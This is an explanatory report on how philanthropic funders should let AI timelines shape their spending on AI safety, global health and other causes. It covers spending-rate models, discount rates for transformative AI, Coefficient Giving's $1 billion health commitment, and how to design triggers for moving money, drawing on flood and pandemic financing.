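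New evidence can also move beliefs away from the truth, which climate researchers call negative learning. Scientists lowered their projections of ozone loss in the early 1980s, shortly before the discovery of the hole over Antarctica. Negative learning may also have affected policy on the West Antarctic ice sheet and on energy and population. Bayesian simulations show that it can lead to large losses even when people update correctly, if their model leaves out something important. The formula for the value of information can't reveal this problem, because it relies on the funder's own model for the reliability of the evidence. In the example, a funder who thinks a signal is right 90% of the time, when it is right only 70% of the time, will switch after bad news and would have done better without the signal.

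### How fast should a safety funder spend?

*The optimal timing of spending on AI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to turn AI timelines into a budget. It models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk by donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Each year the funder divides spending between research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

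Both kinds of spending have sharply diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research in a year. Influence also fades, losing half its strength in under three years, and gets more expensive as others compete for it. Research and influence combine into a level of preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder maximises:

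U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) is the timeline, Q(t) is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t, and the last factor is a 2% yearly discount, mainly for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless. The table gives the share of capital the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of it going well would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

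| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

Donors were actually spending at most 3% a year. Compared with a constant 4%, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. (These are relative increases, so a 39% gain would turn a 10% chance into about 14%.)

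The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes only five. When he later treated nearly all of them as uncertain, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. A funder who accepts that the other inputs are guesses has much less reason to choose an extreme budget.

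The model can also include a warning shortly before AGI, after which the funder knows the arrival date exactly. If the funder can then spend a tenth of the money in six months, the objective rises by 36%. If the warning comes a year ahead and the funder can spend a fifth, it rises by 56%. The warning makes it optimal to spend more beforehand, not less, probably in part because Cook and Corlouer assume late spending achieves more when there is already research and influence to build on. A real warning would be less certain than the one in the model.

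### What is a better timeline worth?

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to calculate how much a funder gains by correcting a timeline. It compares a short timeline for AGI, with a median of 2027, to a medium one based on Metaculus, with a median of 2039. In Cook's summary, a funder gains 40% by moving from near certainty in the medium timeline to near certainty in the short one, and 20% by moving the other way. But in discussing the full results, he writes that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines gain more. Because these two accounts conflict, the size of the gains is a better guide than which correction gains more.

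A funder gains almost nothing from information that shifts their probability by less than ten percentage points, and even a move between 40% and 60% barely changes the best schedule. As calculated earlier, six months of measuring time horizons could raise a funder's probability of the faster pace from 50% to 69%, which is about as large a shift.

The 20% and 40% gains also apply only to funders who turn out to be wrong. A funder who is 95% sure of the medium timeline expects to be wrong 5% of the time. If the correction is worth 40% in those cases, learning the truth raises the expected result by about 2%. That may justify paying for a forecast, but not a delay that lowers the expected result by more than 2%. A funder with unusually weak reasons for being so sure should expect to gain more.

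### How far have the inputs dated?

Cook and Corlouer counted $32 billion as the movement's wealth and assumed about $4 billion for AI risk. More than half of the $32 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, but only part of that will ever be available to spend, and only part of the spending will go to AI safety.

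The Metaculus median for AGI also changed after they wrote, from 2040 to 2031. Their 2030 column described a funder whose median date was eight years away, so it now fits one whose median is around 2034. They also used a log-normal curve, which starts at zero and gives AGI very little chance of arriving in the next few years. Several forecasters in earlier sections now think those years are the most likely.

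In their model, donors should spend a higher share each year if the arrival date is earlier or the endowment is larger. The old percentages are no longer usable, but the changes since 2022 mostly strengthen the conclusion that donors were spending too slowly.

Other assumptions were in doubt from the start. A reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought a 2% yearly risk from other catastrophes was far too high, and a lower risk would favour saving. The same reader questioned a result from a second version of the model, in which the community's effort peaks after the most likely date for AGI. Cook and Corlouer explain that this happens because the community's capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI declines. Their explanation is logically sound, but it depends on the community continuing to grow by 20–40% a year.

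### Why another model gives lower rates

Michael Dickens found much lower spending rates with a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. Nobody knows how much research is needed, but everyone dies if too little has been done when AGI arrives. If the median date for AGI is 2050, spending peaks at 3% of capital a year. If the median is only ten years away, donors should spend 5% a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years.

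The two models differ mainly in how they treat leftover money. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance that AGI goes well, so any money unspent when AGI arrives is wasted. Dickens assumes that if people survive, donors can spend what remains on other good things. An earlier draft of his model left out this assumption, and donors in it spent far more each decade, in some cases everything they had. If money keeps its value after AGI, a funder who also cares about other causes should therefore save more than one who cares only about AI risk.

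Dickens says AGI could change the economy so much that charitable capital becomes nearly useless. If so, Cook and Corlouer's higher spending rates are the better guide. In both models, funders should spend faster if TAI will arrive earlier, at least when they have to prepare before it arrives.

### Is money worth more during the transition?

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks large donors should keep most of their money for the intelligence explosion. He and Davidson make the case in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). They argue that investments in AI could grow tenfold or even a hundredfold, and that once AI can replace skilled workers, a foundation could expand without having to find and train people, which is the main limit on many charities today.

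Cook and Corlouer thought the most useful research in the final months would happen in secure laboratories with a few people, so doubling the money would buy only about 4% more of it. But MacAskill expects money to buy large numbers of AI researchers at that point. Cook and Corlouer's model can represent his view if the user enters higher returns for the warning period, so much of the disagreement is about a single input that nobody can yet measure.

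A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a reply written for the funding platform Manifund, proposes 30–50%. It argues that many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of a field's money. If the donor waits instead, and everyone's investments grow tenfold, they will have $10 billion to give to a field that receives $1 trillion a year, or 1% of the total.

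The argument assumes that a donation's effect depends on its share of all giving. That is roughly right if the best projects get funded first and later donors have to fund weaker ones, but wrong if AI creates many more good projects. But Carol N argues that organisations also need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the same reason for funding a larger field before new donors arrive. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks grants that prepare for later giving are often the best option, and he worries that his case fails if philanthropy can grow only through slow real-world experience.

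Mowshowitz rejects the idea of saving money to give later, in remarks that a reader quotes under Carol N's post. He argues that by the time the money becomes available, people will either have lost control or be doing so well that funding is plentiful. Carol N traces the disagreement to MacAskill's view that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. If MacAskill is right, donors will still have a lot to do after the danger of extinction has passed.

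Small donors have less reason to wait, as Forethought also says. They can fund projects that need $50,000 today, and they don't have to spend billions well at short notice. *we need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that they should give early for this reason, before larger funders arrive.

### Does early arrival deserve extra weight?

A funder who gives early arrival a 30% chance might still plan mainly for it if a grant achieves more in that case. In this debate, leverage means how much a given effort achieves if AI reaches a milestone at a given time. If a grant does three times as much good under early arrival as under later arrival, the early case has a weight of 90 (30 × 3) against 70 for the later case, so it should get 56% of the funder's attention. If the grant does only twice as much good, the early case should get 46%.

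People who favour preparing for early TAI point out that few others are doing so and that the risk of AI takeover is higher when there is less time. It is also easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. Research teams built for an early date can continue their work if TAI comes later than expected, whereas a ten-year programme is little help if TAI comes in two years.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes this by comparing worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date leaves more time for money and knowledge to grow and for governments to prepare. Preventing an AI takeover may also achieve more if the future that follows is better. Forethought roughly estimates that a future without a takeover is 30–50% more valuable if full automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a small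 group is less likely to seize power. It also estimates that the 2035 future is 55–90% more valuable than the 2045 one, in which authoritarian countries might have more influence.

An effort that would reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case therefore has to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to be worth as much. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start now can probably do this. It doubts that funders can, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, and it advises them to concentrate on dates closer to 2035. For work on making the future better once people have avoided a takeover, it prefers scenarios in which transformative AI arrives at least ten years from now.

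The estimates of the future's value are guesses about wars, coups and moral progress, and a funder shouldn't move much money because of a 30% difference between them. The argument about how much money a field can absorb is stronger, but it applies to the largest donors. A foundation with $5 million a year can find safety projects to fund in 2027, so its position is closer to the researcher's.

Leverage also changes the value of waiting, because higher stakes can make even mediocre evidence valuable. In the worked example, suppose the fast programme does twice as much good if TAI comes early, yielding 80 if it comes early and still 40 if it comes late. The slow programme remains the better choice today, at 62.5 against 60. But the signal that was right 80% of the time, which was worth nothing before, now raises the expected benefit from 62.5 to 78.5. If the delay halves what the fast programme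 can do before an early TAI, though, its yield in that case falls back to 40 and the signal is worthless again. This is a serious problem for safety funders, since delay does the most damage when TAI arrives early.

### Do funders already know enough?

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think the debate about dates is mostly a distraction. They argue that the risk has been too high and too close for years, and that a pause would be a good idea on almost any timeline. They also report that people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 for quicker but worse ones, as if work after the median date had no value. If the median is 2030, a project that matures in 2031 still has nearly an even chance of finishing before the milestone.

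This is the zero-value case from the start of the section, where one option is best at every plausible date, so evidence about the date can't improve the choice. It applies to more than pauses. Coefficient Giving says in its announcement that most of its work on AI and biosecurity is worth doing even if powerful AI is a long way off, so it has little to gain by delaying that work. A health funder can make the same argument for malaria nets.

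Others reply that the timing still matters for many decisions, and that credible forecasts have persuaded governments and other newcomers to take AI seriously. That persuasive effect is a reason to fund forecasting, but not a reason to delay a grant. The timing does matter when the options are close in value. A foundation deciding between a fifteen-year schools programme and cash transfers might reasonably choose differently at a 20% chance of TAI by 2032 than at 60%. It can fund the cash transfers this year and postpone only the long commitment, provided it can name a result it expects within the next year or two that would change its mind.

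## How have funders acted on their timelines so far?

The largest recent grant decision in which a funder cited its AI timelines was for global health. On 23 July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that looks for the cheapest ways to save and improve lives, mostly in poor countries. The new commitment roughly equals Coefficient Giving's total giving in 2025, as reported in its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

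### Why Coefficient Giving spent more on health

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives three reasons for the increase. The most important is that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the coming years, some from other donors and some from its main backer, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. If others will pay for the best remaining opportunities later, it makes sense to fund more of them now, while saving a life is still cheaper. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand before they can use larger sums.

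AI progress is a secondary reason. If people handle transformative AI safely, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need far less health aid. In that case, a fixed health budget would do more good if the funder spent it sooner. The third reason is that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster.

To spend this much, Coefficient Giving lowered its funding bar, the minimum cost-effectiveness it requires of a grant, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, each dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For health programmes, this means Coefficient Giving will pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, compared with about $50 under the old bar.

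GiveWell measures cost-effectiveness in different units and had already lowered its bar from 8x to 6x. Coefficient Giving converts GiveWell's 6x to about 1,300x in its own units, so GiveWell's weakest grants still looked a third better than Coefficient Giving's. That was the main argument for sending so much of the extra money to GiveWell. But the conversion is rough. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), which Coefficient Giving published seven months earlier, reports that a review of the same conversion had made GiveWell's grants look 44% better.

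Coefficient Giving doesn't say how much of the extra $825 million is due to AI. The two leaders behind the decision, Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, have different timelines, but they could still agree because shorter timelines, richer future donors and an impatient foundation all favoured spending sooner.

AI may also matter more to the decision than its second place suggests. Coefficient Giving writes that the future money depends on "extremely volatile assets", which it doesn't name. Commenters on *Eric Dalva’s Quick takes* think these include shares in Anthropic. If they are right, fast AI progress both shortens timelines and makes future donors richer, while a slump in AI would weaken both arguments for spending now.

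Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (September 2026) describes the expected money as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that giving directed to health. If each number is half what Coefficient Giving expects, the total will be an eighth of the expected amount. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero, and plans to change course later if necessary.

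### More money for health and for AI

Coefficient Giving increased its funding for both AI and health, although shorter timelines might be expected to move money from health to AI. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for the safety lab Redwood Research, and it reports that Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Dalva objected that money for AI, biosecurity and several other causes would do more good over ten years than money for health. Others replied that the health grant hardly competed with those causes, and quoted Moskovitz as saying that budgets were "surging" in every category.

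Because the total grew, we can't tell from this decision what Coefficient Giving would cut if it had to choose. Its argument about TAI concerns how fast to spend money it has already set aside for health. Shorter timelines could still be a reason to set aside less for health and more for AI.

Spending faster is also different from funding programmes that work faster. One grant that Coefficient Giving describes will buy 90 million mosquito nets to be distributed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell estimates that the nets will prevent about 67,000 deaths. Most of that benefit will arrive within about three years.

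Coefficient Giving's Launchpad Funds program, announced in September, will take longer to pay off than the nets. The program will spend up to three years helping each new health fund start, hoping the fund can then absorb $100 million or more from other donors. GiveWell also aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding between 2027 and 2032. If TAI ends most of the need for health aid by 2030, some of this preparation will be wasted. The value of the new funds therefore depends more on TAI coming late than the value of the nets does.

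### Preparing health work for TAI

In June 2026, Coefficient Giving also invited proposals on what TAI would mean for health and poverty. In *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, it acknowledges that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth isn't focused on TAI. It offers $10–30 million, which is 1–3% of the sum for GiveWell's recommendations.

The call describes several possible futures. AI might compress decades of medical progress into a few years, so that the main obstacles become approving new treatments and getting them to poor people. It might speed up drug design but not clinical trials or manufacturing. It might produce enough growth to end poverty without ensuring that the poor receive any of the gains. Or it might take over call-centre and software work, closing off one of the ways poor countries have grown richer.

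Suggested projects include building the capacity to run clinical trials in poor countries, helping governments whose tax revenue depends on wages, and quarterly tracking of AI's effect on outsourcing jobs. The call excludes work on catastrophic risks, which has its own fund, and projects that simply use AI to improve health. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect anyone to work out which future will arrive, and it plans to make different bets for different futures.

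One suggested project, costing under $100,000, would study how cost-effectiveness estimates should change if TAI is coming. Coefficient Giving committed the extra $825 million a month after the call opened, before any such study could have been finished. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna gives an argument for committing money before the research is done. Coefficient Giving identified lead poisoning as a promising cause in 2019 but moved slowly, partly because it decided to wait for more data, while lead kept irreversibly harming children's brains. She says AI has come to feel urgent to her, and that global health feels no less urgent than before.

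### Funders who leave timelines out

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) does not mention AI timelines. GiveWell attributes its growth to a research team that has doubled to 79 people, larger grants, cuts in foreign aid and a lower funding bar. It sets the bar where it expects to be able to fund everything above it, and estimates that the latest reduction in the bar may add $90 million of grants this year. A donor's AI timeline can therefore affect GiveWell's grants even if GiveWell never adopts a timeline itself. One employee, speaking personally in the comments on *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, says that growing worry about transformative AI has made quick impact more attractive.

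Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, considered how extinction risk should affect its discount rate and decided not to form its own view. In *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, a member of its team explains that a high risk of extinction would justify a higher rate, but a growing supply of good giving opportunities could cancel the effect. More research would still leave considerable uncertainty, so the organisation uses the 3.5% rate from the British government's guidance.

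The Gates Foundation expects AI to change its work but hasn't sped up its giving because of it. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that generative AI could dramatically alter every field the foundation works in, and that the foundation wants to be a "steady, predictable, and reliable" funder. In a letter quoted in Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026), he says he expects the damage from aid cuts to last a few years but thinks generosity can return. Steady funding makes most sense if health aid works in the 2030s much as it does now.

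A proposal from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, favours slow programmes the most. It calls for spending $2.55 billion a year on partnerships with governments, mostly as money for their health budgets, because institutions keep working after the funding ends, unlike supplies of nets and medicines. That advantage would shrink if TAI were five years away.

Chris Conrad, who makes grants for alternative proteins, argues in *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* (2026) that most funders outside AI give too little weight to the chance that TAI comes soon. He puts at least a 50% chance on TAI within one to six years. He compares the situation to 2024, when health and climate funders mostly failed to prepare for a Trump victory, even though it had about even odds. They then lost the American aid agency USAID and much of the country's climate spending. At a minimum,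 he recommends making more grants that would still be useful if TAI came soon.

### How a timeline enters a cost-effectiveness estimate

A funder can account for its timeline in the discount rate it uses. At a rate r, a benefit t years from now counts for 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of the same benefit today. Extra income in 30 years counts for 31% as much as the same income today at a rate of 4%, and 13% as much at 7%.

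GiveWell (2020) set its discount rate at 4%, the sum of three parts. It included 1.7 points because people will be richer later and so gain less from extra income, and 0.9 points for benefits that compound over time, such as better nutrition, and that its estimates otherwise miss. The remaining 1.4 points cover "temporal uncertainty", the yearly chance that some large change stops the expected benefits from arriving. GiveWell's examples are catastrophe, political instability and major changes in economic structure, so TAI belongs in this part. One of the two researchers who worked on the rate preferred 6%.

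If TAI would end a benefit and has a 5% chance of arriving each year, distant benefits shrink in almost the same way as if the funder had added five points to the discount rate. To turn a median into a constant hazard rate, use:

h = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

If transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within n years, and the annual chance stays constant until it arrives, that annual chance is 1 − 0.5^(1/n). For seven years, this is 9.4%.

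The 2022 essay *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* applied this formula to two forecasts from that time and added about half a point for other upheavals. It then calculated the effect on deworming, which pays off mainly through higher earnings decades later. The last row of the table applies the same method to a median at the end of 2033.

| Median for TAI | Yearly hazard | Discount rate | Fall in deworming's value, compared with 4% |
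|---|---|---|---|
| 37 years away (AI Impacts survey, 2022) | 1.9% | 5% | 19% |
| 18 years away (Cotra, 2022) | 3.8% | 7% | about 45% |
| 7 years away | 9.4% | 12.6% | 77% |

The 77% figure is based on an assumed steady rise in income that starts eight years after treatment and lasts forty years. This simple pattern also reproduces the essay's 19% and 45% figures.

A constant hazard rate discounts later benefits too heavily when the timeline has a long tail. Suppose a funder thinks the right rate is equally likely to be 4% or 20%. Averaging deworming's value under the two rates leaves 55% of the original figure, but using the average rate of 12% leaves only 25%. The companion essay *GiveWell misuses discount rates* therefore argues for using a range of rates instead of a single one.

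GiveWell thanked the essay's author for the entry but doesn't appear to have changed the rate. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, still treat it as 4%. They also point out that it applies to proportional gains in income. If incomes grow by 3% a year, a fixed sum becomes a smaller proportion of income each year, so a 4% rate on proportional gains is equivalent to a rate of more than 7% on fixed sums. Anyone comparing GiveWell's rate with another organisation's has to check whether each applies to proportional gains or fixed sums.

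In *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, Rethink Priorities spent less time on temporal uncertainty, the part of the rate where TAI belongs, because its researchers expected progress there to be harder or major recommendations less likely. Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, another charity evaluator, suggested a discount rate of 4.8%, which would lower deworming's value by about 15%.

### Would TAI really end the benefits?

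Readers of the 2022 essay objected that TAI might take years to affect the poorest countries. If TAI didn't end the income gains until ten years after it arrived, the 77% fall in the table would shrink to about half. The essay's author replied that the delay would probably be short, because truly transformative AI would transform things quickly. But Coefficient Giving's own scenarios include one where new treatments exist but poor people can't get them.

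The second objection concerns programmes that save lives. GiveWell doesn't discount deaths averted, so a higher discount rate barely affects the main benefit of a malaria net. If TAI goes well, a child saved by a net may also live longer and better than GiveWell assumes. For example, if the child would normally live another 60 years, but there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that cuts this to 5 years and a 20% chance of medical progress that extends it to 100, the average is 62.5 years. These probabilities are invented, and the average would fall below 60 for a funder who thinks catastrophe is more likely than medical progress. Joshi notes that GiveWell is inconsistent, since the risk of catastrophe lowers its estimate for income but not for lives.

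The dispute also affects less money than it did in 2022. GiveWell doesn't expect even a 10% rate to change its list of top charities, because all of them save lives. GiveWell (2025) is also gradually leaving deworming, for reasons unrelated to AI. Worm infections have fallen sharply in Kenya, and the programmes are small for the staff time they take. The dispute matters more to funders of schools, because nearly all the benefits of schooling come later.

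### Fast and slow programmes

Tristan Cook, who also built the spending model for AI safety, published a simpler model in 2022 for funders of global health and animal welfare. It divides their options into fast programmes, such as pain relief, and slow ones, such as schooling and animal welfare laws, whose benefits fade over time.

Each year the funder decides how much to spend on fast and slow programmes, both of which have diminishing returns, and invests the rest. The model adds the benefit of that year's fast spending to the benefits still flowing from past slow spending. It multiplies the sum by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived yet, discounts it for other risks, and then adds up all the years. A further term covers the chance of a one-year warning, after which the funder spends everything left on fast programmes.

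Cook ran the model with two timelines. The first had a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2061, and the second had 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040. In both, the best fast programme did five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much in the long run. Investments grew by 5% a year, the discount rate was 3%, and the chance of a warning was 50%. Under the earlier timeline, the funder spent more on fast programmes.

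On those inputs, the slow and fast programmes are worth roughly the same at a hazard rate of 12% a year, which puts the median arrival of transformative AI a little under six years away. If the slow programme produces 1 unit of benefit in its first year and 20 in total, its benefits fade by about 5% a year. With the 3% discount rate and a hazard rate of h, it is worth 1/(0.08 + h), compared with 5 for the fast programme. The slow programme is still better on Ord's timeline, which has a median twelve years away. On the earlier Kokotajlo timeline, with a hazard rate of 10–15%, the two are about equal.

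Cook intended the model as an illustration and warned that its results are sensitive to the inputs. The model assumes that slow benefits stop when AGI arrives (see the objections above) and that the supply of good programmes stays the same. A funder could spend everything in the last year only if somebody had already built the organisations to receive the money.

A commenter made the more basic criticism that it would seem almost like a parody for someone convinced that AGI was about to change the world to buy a last round of quick welfare improvements instead of trying to influence what happened. Cook replied that these causes are worthwhile in their own right, and that so much money is already set aside for them that even a small chance of needing such a plan justifies some thought. Conrad faced the same criticism in 2026 and largely accepted it. He is considering changing fields, but thinks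 most health and animal grantmakers will stay in the fields they know.

### Which way shorter timelines push each cause

For a funder who stays in a cause, shorter timelines affect both how fast to spend and what to buy.

| Cause | Effect of a shorter timeline | What could weaken or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Spend faster, on work that is ready before dangerous models are | Money may buy far more research once AI can do it |
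| Programmes that save lives soon | Spend a fixed pot faster | Poor countries may need aid long after TAI arrives |
| Deworming, schooling and other slow gains in income | Fund less, or choose faster programmes | TAI may take decades to change work in poor countries |
| Medical research | Move from discovery to trials, approval and delivery | AI may speed up discovery less than expected |
| Alternative proteins | Move from laboratory work to regulation and policy | Products may still need years of ordinary research |

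The last two rows follow from the June call for proposals and from Conrad's argument that funders should look for whatever will hold a field back once research gets faster. A shorter timeline makes new trial sites and regulators more valuable, but it also leaves less time to set them up, which takes years. A funder could finish them before TAI arrives if it is ten years away, but if it is two years away, the funder would do better to pay existing trial sites and regulators to take on more work.

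## How should a funder set triggers for moving money?

A funder can decide in advance which observations will move money between causes, and how much. Aid agencies and flood engineers already work this way. Some of their triggers released money before a disaster, but one did not release it during the kind of emergency it was designed for.

### Three triggers that others have used

In 2020 the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) tried paying before a disaster rather than after. UN officials agreed on a plan for monsoon floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020) specified which forecasts would release the money, each agency's share, and what the agencies would do with it. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approved the plan on 26 June.

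*Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) describes the trigger's two steps. Agencies would start preparing if a global flood model showed, ten days ahead, a more than 50% chance that the river would carry over 100,000 cubic metres of water a second for three days. They would hand out aid if the government's five-day forecast put the water more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level. The planners cared about floods that reach 1 metre above that level, when water enters people's houses, but they set the threshold lower because the forecast was usually wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres.

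The global model passed 50% on 4 July, and CERF allocated the money within four hours, its fastest allocation ever. It could act this quickly because it had already approved the plan and the letters to the agencies. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, CERF released $5.2 million for cash, livestock feed, storage drums and hygiene kits. The government's forecast passed its threshold less than a week later. The aid reached about 200,000 people.

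Hassan reports that, on records going back to 1987, the global model would have triggered preparations five times, but the water reached the second threshold only twice after those triggers. The water also passed the second threshold three times without an early trigger. The pilot could tolerate these errors because agencies held back the aid until the second forecast, and because CERF would pay on the second forecast even if the first had missed the flood. CERF used the approach in Bangladesh again in July 2024 and paid out $6.2 million, according to Daily Sun's *UN disburses $6.2M to support vulnerable flood-hit families in Bangladesh* (2024).

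The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility was much slower. The Bank launched it in 2016, after the slow response to Ebola in West Africa, and in 2017 arranged up to $425 million of insurance for the world's poorest countries. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold at once:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
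- there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the countries the Bank lends to;
- more than one country had 20 or more deaths;
- more than 20% of the cases were confirmed;
- the number of cases was growing exponentially.

COVID-19 first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020, but the calculation also needed the following week's data, so the independent firm that checked the conditions didn't report until mid-April. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. They had to wait until mid-May for payouts, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020). The last of the money arrived by the end of September.

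In the facility's defence, the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions. Its record on Ebola is harder to defend. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* reported that the insurance had paid nothing after 2,169 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, apparently because too few people had died in any other country. The facility's cash fund, which its steering body could release without these conditions, paid $61.4 million for two Congolese outbreaks.

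Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* calls the technical work behind the World Bank's pandemic insurance meticulous. But the designers had to choose between paying early, which would sometimes mean overreacting, and waiting until an outbreak was sure to become a pandemic. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argues that they chose wrongly, and that simpler triggers that pay out sooner and more often would be worth the extra cost. The World Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020.

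Engineers on the Thames face a slower problem with a much longer lead time. After the floods of 1953, it took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and the defences around it. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) describes how planners decide when to start on the next system. They monitor indicators such as the sea level and the number of times the Barrier closes each year. For each indicator, they find the level at which the present defences stop being good enough and estimate when the indicator will reach it. They set the decision date by counting back the time needed to plan and build something better, then move it earlier because the estimate is uncertain.

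The Environment Agency, which runs the plan, checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full update. The Agency moved the deadline for choosing the Barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. It also raised the planning time for some downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The planners had underestimated how long their own work would take, and a funder could easily make the same mistake.

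The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the Agency needs the right to land for every flood-defence option until it chooses one. If sea-level projections change, the deadlines may move, but the required heights of the defences won't. A funder can likewise fix the indicator level that triggers action and let the expected date move.

### What a trigger has to contain

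A complete trigger for a funder has seven parts.

| Part | What the funder writes down | Example from the floods |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The quantity to watch | Forecast flow of the Jamuna |
| Source | Who publishes it, and a substitute | A global model, then the government's forecast |
| Threshold | The level that calls for action | More than a 50% chance of 100,000 cubic metres a second |
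| Action | What the money will pay for | Getting cash, feed and kits ready |
| Size of the move | How much, and from which budget | $5.2 million from CERF |
| Review date | When someone checks the indicator | Twice a day in Bangladesh, every five years on the Thames |
| Rule for moving back | What would reverse the move | None needed, since agencies spend the money within weeks |

Someone also has to be responsible for announcing that the indicator has passed the threshold. In Bangladesh, a team led by the Red Crescent recorded both forecasts and told the agencies when to start. In a foundation, this could be a named staff member whose own programme neither gains nor loses from the move.

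### Where to put the threshold

Suppose acting costs C, and avoids a loss of L if the event happens. If p is the probability of the event, failing to act costs pL on average. It is therefore worth acting when:

p > C/L

A funder should move money from health to AI safety once the probability that TAI arrives by a given date exceeds C/L, where C is the good the money would have done in health and L is the good it would do in safety if TAI arrives by then. If C is 1 and L is 4, the threshold is 25%. L includes only the harm that the grant would prevent, so a grant that prevents a tenth of a loss of 40 has an L of 4.

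*Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) adds a cost, D, for acting in vain, such as a damaged reputation or the work of undoing preparations. The threshold then becomes (C + D)/(L + D). If D is 1, the threshold rises from 25% to 40%.

People often demand much more certainty than this. In a British pilot of flood alerts, only 9 of 36 advisories (25%) came before a flood. Emergency responders said they could only raise awareness if fewer than 70% of alerts were right. If false alarms carry no extra cost, a 70% threshold makes sense only for an action that costs 70% as much as the loss it would avoid.

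Cheap actions should have much lower thresholds. Vetting safety projects without yet paying for them might cost 0.1 on the same scale, so it would be worth doing at any probability above 2.5%. A funder therefore needs several thresholds, from the lowest for small preparations to the highest for large transfers.

Moving money has costs, such as closing one programme and hiring staff for another. If each move costs an extra 0.2, the funder should move the money to safety when the probability rises above 30% (1.2/4), and move it back only when the probability falls below 20% (0.8/4). Without a gap between the two thresholds, the funder would move the money back and forth whenever the forecast fluctuated around 25%.

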